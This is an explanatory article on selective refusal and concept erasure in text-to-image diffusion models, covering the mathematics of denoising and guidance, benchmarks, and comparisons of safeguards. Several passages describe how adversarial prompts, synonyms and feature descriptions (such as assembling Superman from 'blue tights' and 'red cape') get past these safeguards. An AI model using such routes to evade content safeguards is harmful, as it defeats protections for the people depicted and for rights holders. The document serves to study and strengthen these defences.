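# Selective refusal in image-generating diffusion models: keeping unwanted concepts out of what a model can produce

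## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Selective refusal means making such a model leave a chosen concept (such as nudity, a copyrighted cartoon character or an artist's style) out of its pictures while it continues to produce everything else. Methods differ mostly in which stage of generation they act on.

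### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that much later work builds on. Training takes a picture x₀ from the training set, picks a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 at random, draws random noise ε with one value for every value in the picture, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the picture remains. The network takes xₜ and t as input and outputs an estimate of ε, called the noise prediction. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise.

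Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise at t = 1,000. At each step the network predicts the noise, and a procedure called the sampler subtracts a small fraction of the prediction, rescales the result, adds a little fresh noise and moves on to t − 1. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Newer models need far fewer. For example, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX with 28 steps in *Differential Vector Erasure*.

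Why not subtract all the predicted noise at once? The arithmetic allows it. Turning the mixing formula round gives an estimate of the finished picture, with ε̂ standing for the noise prediction:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

This estimate approximates an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced xₜ once noise was added, as the definitions in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) show. When xₜ is mostly noise, many pictures could have produced it, and their average is a blur. The sampler therefore uses the estimate only to choose its next small step. Overall composition takes shape in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones, so it matters when an intervention is made as well as where.

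### The score

The noise prediction has a second reading, and much of the mathematics of selective refusal depends on it. Write pₜ(x) for the probability density of noisy pictures at level t. The score is the gradient ∇ log pₜ(x): a list with one number for every value in the picture, giving the rate at which the log-probability rises as that value rises. It is an arrow, in other words, from the present unfinished picture towards more probable ones. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, gives the link between the two quantities:

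score ≈ −ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ)

Noise leads away from plausible pictures, so the noise prediction with its sign reversed leads back towards them.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical result from 1982 to show that reversing a known noising process requires only the score at every noise level. Apart from the details of the sampler, the noise predictions therefore determine the model's output space, which is the set of pictures it can produce and the probability of each. Altering those predictions during generation changes the distribution of pictures, even though the network's weights stay the same.

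Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a true score is the gradient of some function, but the output of an ordinary neural network need not be. Formulas derived from exact probabilities therefore hold only approximately when a network estimates the score.

### How the words get in

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the whole procedure from pixels to a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. After the model removes the noise from the latent, a separate network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way. The formulas above stay the same, with the latent in place of the picture.

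The prompt goes through a text encoder, a network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP as the encoder. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a later image model, CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to map pictures and texts into the same vector space, so that a caption's vector is close to that of the picture it describes. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add a second encoder, T5, which *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes as a language model trained on text alone. T5 handles spatial relations and spelled-out words better than CLIP does.

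Writing "no X" in the prompt is not a workable way to refuse X, because text encoders like CLIP handle negation poorly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) note this problem with CLIP in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*: Stable Diffusion almost always draws a mustache when the prompt asks for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache".

Cross-attention passes the text vectors to the picture. At several layers, the network computes a query vector from each location in the unfinished picture, and a key vector and a value vector from each token. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the layer computes

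softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Cross-attention multiplies each location's query with every token's key. A softmax turns each location's products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. One token's weights across all locations form a map of where that token influences the picture. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on steering attention during generation, the maps for "cat" and "bird" match the places where the two animals appear. This makes cross-attention an obvious place to look for a concept to remove.

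Newer designs fit this description less well. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes a model that joins text tokens and picture patches into one sequence for attention, so that information flows in both directions. The word vectors change as they pass through the network, and there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit.

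### Classifier-free guidance

A network that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, Ho and Salimans replace the condition with an empty one, ∅, in a random share of cases, so that a single network can predict noise both with a prompt c and without. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler uses

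ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + s · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c) − w · ε(xₜ, ∅), which is the same formula with s = 1 + w. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the formula gives the plain prompted prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Pictures then match the prompt more closely and vary less.

A made-up example shows a step in full. Let the "picture" have only two values, xₜ = (0.62, 0.28), and let aₜ = 0.36, so that √aₜ = 0.6 and √(1 − aₜ) = 0.8. Suppose the network predicts noise of (0.4, 0.2) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.1) with it. The difference is (0.2, −0.1). With s = 3,

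ε̂ = (0.4, 0.2) + 3 · (0.2, −0.1) = (1.0, −0.1)

The formula for x̂₀ turns each prediction into an estimate of the finished picture. The estimate is (0.5, 0.2) without the prompt, about (0.23, 0.33) with it, and (−0.3, 0.6) with guidance. Guidance moves the estimate three times as far from the unprompted one as the prompt alone does.

The actual step is much smaller. If the noise added at this level has a variance of 0.02, the sampler of Ho and colleagues subtracts 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 times ε̂ from xₜ and divides by √0.98. This gives about (0.601, 0.285), to which the sampler adds a little fresh noise. Each step changes the values only slightly, and the effect of guidance comes from pushing in the same direction over many steps.

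Many refusal methods also start from this formula. In it, c can also be something the user doesn't want. Negative prompting reverses the sign of the push, so that it moves away from a phrase naming what is unwanted.

### What flow matching changes

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are flow-matching models. Esser and colleagues mix picture and noise along a straight line, with t running from 0 (picture) to 1 (noise):

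xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points along the line from the picture x₀ to the noise ε. The sampler follows the predicted velocity v̂ backwards, from noise to picture. This velocity can be converted into a noise prediction with ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v̂.

Kim and colleagues treat noise prediction and velocity prediction as fundamentally equivalent, while Zhang and colleagues, who work on FLUX, maintain that most earlier methods for removing concepts do not transfer readily. Each position seems right about part of the older work. Guidance carries over exactly because its two weights, s and 1 − s, add up to 1, so guiding the velocities and then converting gives the same answer as converting first and guiding afterwards. Older techniques do not carry over automatically if they depend on a particular architecture, such as one with separate cross-attention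 layers, or on the fresh noise that older samplers add at each step.

Straight paths also allow the model to use fewer steps. When Esser and colleagues cut their largest model from 50 steps to 5, a standard measure of fit between picture and prompt fell by only 2.7 percent. A method that corrects the prediction at every step would presumably make fewer and coarser corrections as a result.

### Why unwanted concepts are there at all

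Diffusion models can produce unwanted concepts mostly because those concepts were in the training data. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion was first trained on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from the web. LAION, which compiled them, had marked material that was probably inappropriate but left it in, and Stable Diffusion's developers did not remove it.

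A model trained on such data also learns associations between things, and these add content that the prompt didn't mention. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries, generated 100 pictures for each, and used an automatic classifier to count those with explicit nudity. The classifier flagged an average of 35 percent of the pictures per country, but over 75 percent for Japan. The training data was skewed in the same direction. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90 percent were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across the countries.

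Copyrighted characters appear in the same way. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that most models produce the likeness of Nintendo's Mario when asked for a "video game plumber". Because the prompt doesn't name him, a list of forbidden words does not catch it.

### Where one can intervene

Following the process from the training set to the finished picture, there are six places to act.

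- The training data. Esser and colleagues filtered out sexually explicit images before training at scale. Filtering helps, but Schramowski and colleagues still found biased associations with nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training pictures but not the data behind the text encoder.
- The weights. Developers can train a finished model further so that it loses a concept, or compute changed weights directly from an equation. The literature calls this concept erasure or unlearning.
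- The prompt's encoding. A method can alter the vectors that come out of the text encoder before they reach the picture. SAFREE, which Kim and colleagues build on, does this to the vectors of tokens it detects as unsafe.
- The internal activations, meaning the intermediate values that the network computes during a step, including the output of its attention layers.
- The noise prediction, or the velocity in a flow-matching model. Safe Latent Diffusion acts here, by adding a term to the guidance formula.
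- The finished picture. Stable Diffusion came with a "safety checker", a classifier that looks at each picture after generation and withholds the ones it flags. Similar filters can inspect the prompt before generation starts.

Changes to the encoding, the activations or the prediction happen at inference time (while a trained model is generating a picture) and can leave the weights unchanged.

### The measures

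Studies of these methods use the same few benchmarks. One is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from a public gallery. The prompts cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5 percent of them count as toxic by an automatic text score, but 39 percent of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them counted as inappropriate.

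Two classifiers produced that figure. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 flags a much wider range of inappropriate content, along with some harmless pictures. Papers also use NudeNet differently. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while Zhang and colleagues counted exposed body parts more generally, so nudity figures from different papers are often not comparable.

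FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of a batch of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, using features that an image-recognition network extracts. A lower FID is better. CLIP score measures how similar CLIP's vector for a picture is to its vector for the prompt, and higher is better. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, which are written to defeat a safeguard, that still produce the unwanted concept. Kim and colleagues report a rate of 0.962 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no safeguard, on a set of adversarial prompts for nudity.

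## What selective refusal means

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the phrase in *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation*, where they described a growing interest in "selective refusal techniques to confine the model's output space". Their worry was that users could get violent, pornographic and copyright-infringing pictures out of such models. They sorted the existing countermeasures into four families:

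- Filtering the training data, for example by leaving out all pictures of people.
- Perturbing pictures before anyone scrapes them. An artist makes small changes to a picture before putting it online, so that a model confuses it with an unrelated picture or with one in another style. Glaze and PhotoGuard are tools for this.
- Unlearning, which changes the weights of a finished model.
- Refusal at inference time, which leaves the weights as they are.

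Dong and colleagues favour refusal at inference time. Filtering and perturbation are preventive, so they do little about a model that already exists. Unlearning can fix an existing model, but it changes parameters that all concepts share. It can also be awkward to manage. The fine-tuning method in their comparison needed ten separate models to remove ten kinds of object one at a time, whereas refusal at inference time can switch concepts without new training. The need for separate models is a weaker objection to unlearning now, because *OPSD-Erase* (2026) describes weight edits, computed directly from an equation, that remove many concepts together.

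### The ideal

Confining the output space has an exact meaning. Let p(x | c) be the probability that the original model answers prompt c with picture x. Ideal refusal sets this to zero for every picture that shows the unwanted concept, and rescales the rest so that the total is 1 again:

p\*(x | c) = p(x | c) / Z(c) if x does not show the concept, and 0 if it does

Z(c) is the share of the original model's pictures for prompt c that don't contain the concept. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) gave an early version of this definition in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, for GANs, an older type of image generator. Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026) state it for diffusion models that take a prompt in *EGLOCE*.

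One of Dong and colleagues' test cases is the prompt "a dog is playing in a park", with "ball" as the unwanted concept. The prompt doesn't mention a ball, but one may appear anyway. Suppose it appears in 60 percent of the pictures, with these made-up frequencies:

| Picture | Original model | After ideal refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog chasing a ball | 45% | 0% |
| Dog lying next to a ball | 15% | 0% |
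| Dog running, no ball | 20% | 50% |
| Dog sitting, no ball | 12% | 30% |
| Dog asleep, no ball | 8% | 20% |

Here Z is 0.4, so each ball-free share grows by a factor of 2.5. Running, sitting and sleeping dogs still occur in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2.

A model could also avoid balls by drawing a sleeping dog every time. The ideal is better in a measurable sense, because it departs least from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. For any distribution q that never shows the concept,

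KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p\*) + log(1/Z)

The last term does not depend on q, so the total is smallest when q equals p\*. In the example, the ideal has a divergence of log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. A model that always produced sleeping dogs would have a divergence of log(1/0.08), or about 2.53.

In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) also look for the distribution that departs least from the original, but they describe the gold standard as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, which is a different target. Kong and Chaudhuri illustrate the difference with a toy case. The data follow a standard bell curve, the forbidden region is everything beyond 1.5 in either direction, and the learner can only fit bell curves. Deleting the forbidden samples and fitting again gives a narrower curve, but with plenty of data it would still put about 4 percent of its probability in the forbidden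 region, compared with 13 percent before. Unwanted outputs can also be artefacts of the model with no counterpart in the training data, leaving nothing to delete.

The definition concerns pictures rather than prompts. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, instead start from a set of forbidden prompts. They concede that their method would not address a violent picture produced by an innocent prompt such as "a day in the park", which might happen on rare occasions. The method would likewise not address the ball in the dog picture.

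### Exclusion and selectivity

Selective refusal ideally achieves both exclusion, which means that the model's images do not show the unwanted concept, and selectivity, which means that everything else the model produces stays the same. For example, a model that produces a grey square for every prompt achieves perfect exclusion but no selectivity.

Something close to this has happened in tests. George and colleagues compared eleven weight-editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a vision-language model to check what each picture showed. One method, MACE, scored 1.00 for forgetting when used to remove artistic styles, but accuracy fell to 0.03 on prompts for related concepts and 0.01 on general prompts, compared with 0.89 for the original model. The test setup may partly explain these low accuracies. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept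 Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used MACE to remove single flower species and dog breeds, and the other species and breeds remained recognisable in 43 to 59 percent of cases, which is still a heavy loss but much smaller than the one George and colleagues found.

George and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for images without Pikachu, the cartoon character. The model learned to leave Pikachu out (0.98), but its accuracy on general prompts dropped to 0.33. The reward is equally high for every image without Pikachu, so it does nothing to preserve variety or keep the model following the rest of the prompt.

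Selectivity is hardest to achieve for concepts close to the unwanted one. Shi and colleagues therefore divide selectivity into two requirements. Prompts for neighbouring concepts should produce nearly the same distribution of pictures as before, and the quality and diversity of pictures for unrelated prompts should not change noticeably. A method that removes one dog breed can seem harmless when tested on landscapes but still degrade pictures of other breeds. In the dog-and-ball example, selectivity also applies within a single prompt, so removing the ball should leave the dog and the park intact.

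### Hard and soft exclusion

The zero in the formula makes p\* a hard exclusion, meaning that a picture showing the concept has no chance of appearing. Soft exclusion only makes such pictures rarer. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines both. Its strict condition rules out every unwanted picture on every prompt for the target concept, while its practical one allows unwanted pictures with a small probability δ.

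Practical methods give the soft kind, partly because of how samplers work. A sampler follows gradients, and an all-or-nothing rule doesn't supply any. A slight change to a picture deep inside the forbidden region leaves it forbidden, so the rule gives no direction in which to push. Ahn and colleagues call the hard constraint intractable and replace it with a graded penalty. George and colleagues do the same when they define their target:

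new probability ∝ p(x | c) · exp(−β · E(x))

The energy E(x) measures how strongly the picture shows the concept, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the dog example, let E be 1 for every picture with a ball and 0 for the others. With β = 3, the weight of the ball pictures shrinks to about a twentieth of its original value, and their share falls from 60 percent to about 7 percent. With β = 5, it falls to about 1 percent. No finite β brings it to zero. The pictures without a ball keep the same frequencies relative to one another for any β.

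Approximation also lets unwanted images through. Kim and colleagues define a target that gives these images zero probability, but one factor in their formula takes too much computation, so they replace it with a tuned constant. On adversarial prompts for nudity, their method alone lowers the attack success rate from 96.2 percent to 63.3 percent. Adding a negative prompt lowers the rate to 46.9 percent.

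A soft exclusion may be good enough, depending on the concept and the number of pictures. A rate of one in 10,000 still means about 100 unwanted pictures per million. It also matters what the rate is averaged over. George and colleagues limit the average evidence of the concept over a whole population of prompts, whereas Zhang, Cheng and colleagues limit the probability for each target prompt separately. If the only requirement is an average rate below 1 percent, a prompt that makes up 0.5 percent of requests could produce the concept every time. A limit on the average is therefore little protection against someone searching for a prompt that produces the concept.

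### A picture instead of an apology

A chatbot usually refuses a request in words. The refusal is a text, so developers can train the model to produce it more often. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes erasure in text models as making every undesired text improbable, and mentions one method that also promotes refusals.

A diffusion model can only return pictures. If it selectively refuses to draw balls, a user who asks for a dog in a park still gets that picture, without a ball. This is less disruptive than a refusal in words, and it can apply to one element of a request. But the user isn't told that anything was left out, so someone who explicitly asked for a ball may conclude that the model is bad at drawing them. Stable Diffusion's safety checker is more like a chatbot's refusal, since it withholds the whole picture.

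### When the prompt asks for the unwanted concept

The formula works well when the concept turns up by accident, but badly when the prompt is just "a ball". If every picture the original model makes for this prompt shows a ball, Z is zero and p\* is undefined. If 99 percent do, ideal refusal makes the other 1 percent, where the model failed to follow the prompt, a hundred times more frequent.

The soft version doesn't solve this. If all the pictures have the same energy, the penalty cancels out in the rescaling and nothing changes. If their energies differ, the model shifts towards whichever pictures are least recognisable as balls.

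Dong and colleagues' main example has a milder form of the same problem. The prompt is "Mickey mouse eats ice cream" and the unwanted concept is "Disney characters". The ice cream should stay, but the original model's distribution for this prompt hardly indicates who should eat it instead, because nearly all of its pictures presumably show Mickey.

A method needs a rule for what to draw in place of a forbidden concept. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) assign each forbidden prompt a permitted "reference" prompt, with the offending words replaced, and train the model to respond as if it had received the reference prompt. For example, if a prompt describes a bird with black feathers and a white belly, the edited model should drop the white belly but keep the rest. *SELECT* (2025) treats such redirection as the general pattern of concept erasure and calls the substitute an anchor.

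Papers disagree on how to choose the anchor. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) uses the empty prompt by default because picking a substitute for each concept by hand is difficult and ambiguous. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends a close relative, to limit side effects on other concepts. For instance, a garbage truck should become a moving van, not a "waste collection vehicle", because that synonym would bring the garbage truck back. George and colleagues argue that fixed anchors can be unstable or semantically biased and do without them, which leaves them with the difficulty about "a ball".

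Edited models often draw something arbitrary in place of an erased concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model with "dog" erased often responds to "image of a dog" with a coherent but unrelated picture, much as it would to a random string of letters. Some of the methods they tested tended to produce the same substitute each time, while others gave varied results. Refusal can also fail when the prompt names the concept. Dong and colleagues' method, which subtracts a concept's features inside the attention layers, still produced recognisable churches in 85.2 percent of pictures when the prompt asked for a church.

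A closely related concept seems the most useful substitute when the problem is copyright, since an original cartoon character eating ice cream gives the user most of what they asked for. There is less reason to substitute something similar when the request itself is objectionable, and an unrelated picture or a written refusal may then be better. The choice depends on the purpose of the restriction, so it is up to whoever deploys the model.

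### Names in use

Researchers use the term "concept erasure" in different ways. Shakibania and colleagues reserve it for methods that permanently alter the weights, and contrast it with steering during generation. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the term for both. Ahn and colleagues call their method concept erasure, although it works entirely at inference time. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, define concept erasure as suppressing concepts "while preserving everything else" and present their own method as an example, though they state that it does not remove the concept from the weights.

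The term "training-free" is also ambiguous. *TEA* (2026) and Shi and colleagues both apply it to methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and to methods that compute new weights from an equation.

Dong and colleagues also use "refusal at inference time" broadly, to include classifiers that check the finished picture. Their example is a study of Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, call inference-time methods "external" because the model itself stays frozen. *OPSD-Erase* likewise groups prompt filters, output checkers and guidance during generation, since anyone with the code and weights can remove all of them.

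Grouping guidance with filters makes sense when the concern is tampering, but it hides a difference in what the user receives, because guidance changes the picture and a filter only releases or blocks it. Naming methods by what they act on is clearer. Weight editing acts on the parameters, refusal inside the model acts on the computation that produces a picture, and an external filter acts on the prompt or the finished picture.

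## What counts as an unwanted concept

The formula for ideal refusal assumes that every picture either shows the unwanted concept or does not. Developers have to specify that distinction for a machine with a word, a group of phrases, pairs of prompts, example pictures or a classifier, and each of these picks out a slightly different set of pictures.

### Ways to specify a concept

The easiest way to specify an unwanted concept is with a single word. Banning that word from prompts misses synonyms and can interfere with ordinary use, as Dong and colleagues point out. The word covers more when a method feeds it to the model itself. In *Growth Inhibitors for Suppressing Inappropriate Image Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) computed a cross-attention map for "nude" while the model worked on a prompt that contained no such word. The map highlighted the relevant part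 of the picture, and synonyms of "nude" also gave usable maps.

A model whose weights have been edited to remove an object by name can still draw that object when the prompt uses a synonym. Bui, Vu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. With Concept Ablation, one of the editing methods they tested, an image classifier had the removed object among its top five guesses for 3 percent of pictures when the prompt used the original name, but for 33 percent when it used a synonym.

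A group of phrases covers more wordings than a single phrase. Tu, Sebe and colleagues (2025) build a vocabulary of words related to the target, and Dong and colleagues combine the encodings of many prompts into one vector at their centre. Combining them works less well if the prompts mean different things, because the centre may not be close to any of them.

Subtracting one prompt from another that differs only in the unwanted concept isolates that concept. With "a man holding a gun" and "a man holding an umbrella", the man and the holding cancel out, and the second prompt also indicates what to draw instead. Real pairs are rarely this clean. For *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) had a language model write 210 pairs of unsafe and harmless terms. "Riot" and "protest" are a good match, but "stabbing" and "pinpointing" differ in much more than harmfulness. Still, the exact wording seems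 to matter little. When Park and colleagues had two other language models write new pairs, their safeguard kept the attack success rate between 12 and 21 percent on the hardest of three sets of adversarial prompts.

Example images can define concepts that are hard to put into words, such as a drawing style. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes a concept by prompts together with the undesirable images they produce, because what a model has learned about a concept does not transfer neatly from text to images. But if the examples have something else in common, such as a green hill behind a character in every image, that may become part of the concept too. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Text Prompts* that naive use of example images can remove such unrelated content.

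A classifier judges the picture regardless of the prompt. It works only for concepts it has been trained to recognise, and Bui and colleagues found no reliable classifier for artists' styles. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the confidence at which a picture counts as showing the concept. When Bui and colleagues ran the nudity detector NudeNet on pictures from edited models, it flagged 13.8 percent of those made with Concept Ablation at a threshold of 0.3 and 1.7 percent at 0.8. The ranking of methods also changed with the threshold. ESD did better than UCE at 0.5 (2.4 percent flagged against 3.4) but slightly worse at 0.7 (0.74 percent against 0.68).

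### Cases that are hard to specify

An unwanted concept can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't name it. Dong and colleagues give the example of removing grapes from "a basket of fruit", where the prompt has no word for grapes to delete and the other fruit should stay. Chen and colleagues took a prompt that led to unrequested nudity and tried weakening the word whose attention map best matched the unwanted concept. That word was "on", and weakening it changed the whole figure, while weakening the noun for the person changed only the face. The name of the unwanted concept therefore has to come from outside the prompt. The amount of the concept also varies between pictures, so a fixed strength of removal is too weak for some and distorts others. Chen and colleagues train a small extra network to choose the strength.

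An unwanted concept is harder to remove when it contains the subject of the prompt. "Glasses" and "a blonde girl" are largely independent, so a model can drop one and keep the other. But a request for Mickey Mouse is already a request for a Disney character, so pushing the image away from Disney characters also pushes it away from the prompt. A narrower concept is easier to separate from the rest of the request. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) separates the protected character from the generic "cartoon mouse", and scores a picture on whether a detector finds Mickey and whether the generic features are present. However, narrow concepts need an entry for each character, whereas "Disney character" covers them all.

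**A character can be recognisable without being named.** Finding the descriptions that evoke a character takes a search. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* describes one in which GPT-4 proposes keywords and descriptions, and a ranking step picks those most likely to trigger the character. Removing the name may not help much. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that a model that has unlearned "Superman" may still assemble him from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape", which nobody would want to ban individually. The unwanted concept here is a likeness, which example pictures or an image classifier can probably specify better than words.

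Some elements are harmful only together. Children and wine are both harmless, but a picture of children drinking wine shows underage drinking. Nie and colleagues define the task by a combination of concepts, c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ, and the theme it expresses. The model should become much less likely to produce that theme but remain nearly as capable of everything else, including children and wine separately. Removing one combination isn't enough, since "boys drink beer" has the same theme. Nie and colleagues therefore use two language-model agents, one to list related combinations and one to check them.

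In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested existing safeguards on 51 pairs of concepts that are safe separately but unsafe together, such as a syringe and white powder. Stable Diffusion's safety filter caught none of the resulting pictures, and Q16 caught 53 percent. Extra training raised one detector's rate from 21 to 91 percent on pairs it had seen in training, but only to 68 percent on new pairs.

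Removing concepts from the model made harmful combinations less common, but much of the improvement came from models failing to draw one of the two elements. On ten of the pairs, the unmodified SDXL model avoided the harmful combination for 23 percent of prompts, and the best of nine methods raised this to 45 percent. Among pictures that contained both elements, the harmless share rose only from 6 percent to 15 percent at most. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because an automatic evaluator made these judgements and the harm in some pairs is a matter of interpretation.

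### Is unsafety a single property?

Dong and colleagues observe that violence is hard to represent with a single vector, because descriptions of it may concern physical force, potential harm or psychological consequences. Their method still reduced the share of inappropriate pictures in the violence category of the I2P prompts from 43 to 9 percent, about as low as in the other categories. The difficulty may matter less in practice than they feared, at least on that benchmark.

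"Unsafe" is an even broader concept, and many safeguards treat it as a single concept. SAFREE, for example, takes a list of unsafe terms from several categories and finds the directions along which their encodings mostly lie. It then moves the encodings of suspicious tokens away from the subspace these directions span. *Keep It CALM* examines whether unsafe terms have enough in common for this to work.

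Park and colleagues used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose vectors have 768 numbers. A language model wrote 30 terms for each of the seven I2P categories, from harassment to violence. For comparison, the researchers used lists from unrelated harmless categories and groups of similar dog breeds.

If unsafety were a single property, the unsafe categories should share directions, as similar dog breeds do. Park and colleagues measured overlap on a scale where 1 means that two subspaces coincide and about 0.01 is expected by chance.

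| Categories compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 |
| Unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |

The unsafe categories have hardly more in common than unrelated harmless ones. When Park and colleagues built a subspace from six unsafe categories, it captured far less of the seventh than of those six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. The subspace for a single category also depends on the word list. Subspaces built from two separate samples of five terms in the same unsafe category overlapped by only 0.34, and those built from two samples of ten overlapped by 0.56. Harmless categories were about as unstable (0.37 and 0.62).

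The effective rank of a set of terms is roughly the number of directions the terms spread over. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since seven categories of rank 22 with nothing in common would reach about 160 at most. Whichever figure is right, no small set of directions covers all the unsafe terms, and adding more directions has drawbacks too.

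A large set also affects harmless terms. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, such as "river" and "bread". It recognised 94.5 percent of unseen unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of ordinary terms, but it also flagged 27 percent of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects (combat sports, historical conflict, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery). Removing the pooled unsafe directions from the encodings distorted these neighbouring terms more than ordinary ones, and the distortion grew with the number of directions removed. T5 and a larger version of CLIP showed a similar pattern.

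The 27 percent figure may overstate the problem, because the classifier's training data contained no neighbouring terms, and it might have learned to separate them if it had been trained on them. The study also measured short phrases in a text encoder rather than finished pictures. But the distortion result does not depend on the classifier, and it is directly relevant to methods that remove the same directions from every prompt.

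Park and colleagues' alternative, CALM, tailors its correction to each prompt. It compares the prompt with the 210 pairs and selects up to three categories in which the prompt is closer to the unsafe terms than to their harmless counterparts. If no category matches, it changes nothing. Otherwise, it moves only the unsafe tokens towards the harmless side and, during the first 30 percent of the steps, also subtracts the unsafe direction from the guidance term.

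On MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts, CALM reduced the attack success rate from 96.2 to 18.2 percent, while SAFREE reduced it to 60.3 percent. On another set, Ring-A-Bell, CALM reached 7.6 percent, but so did SAFREE combined with a second safeguard. A fixed list of directions can therefore be part of an effective defence against some prompts. CALM was much weaker on FLUX.1, where the rate on Ring-A-Bell fell only from 73.4 to 43.0 percent. In a small test, allowing all seven categories instead of three left the attack success rate unchanged, so the matched pairs probably contribute more than the limit on categories does.

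### How removing one concept affects others

Bui and colleagues mapped how the removal of one concept damages others, using 25 object classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They removed one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by weight editing, then generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 and counted how many an image classifier recognised. The effect of removing concept a on concept b is

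Δ(a, b) = G₀(b) − Gₐ(b)

where G₀(b) is the share of recognisable pictures of b from the original model and Gₐ(b) the share after the removal of a. One can picture the result as a graph, with a point for each concept and an arrow from a to b as thick as Δ(a, b).

Most of the thick arrows stay within a group. Removing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, damaged pictures of the other dogs but hardly affected most vehicles or buildings. The arrows are also asymmetric, so removing one concept can harm another more than the reverse. Whatever Bui and colleagues removed, the model got worse at drawing the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells. The original model already drew both unreliably. Removing "nudity", "gun", "Van Gogh" or "Taylor Swift" had little effect on the 25 concepts except these two. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave a similar graph, with the projector in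 place of the oboe.

A similarity score between two concepts can't fully predict how much removing one will damage the other, because the score is the same in both directions while the damage depends on which concept is removed. Anyone drawing a boundary around an unwanted concept needs to check its closest neighbours and also any concepts the model draws poorly, even unrelated ones.

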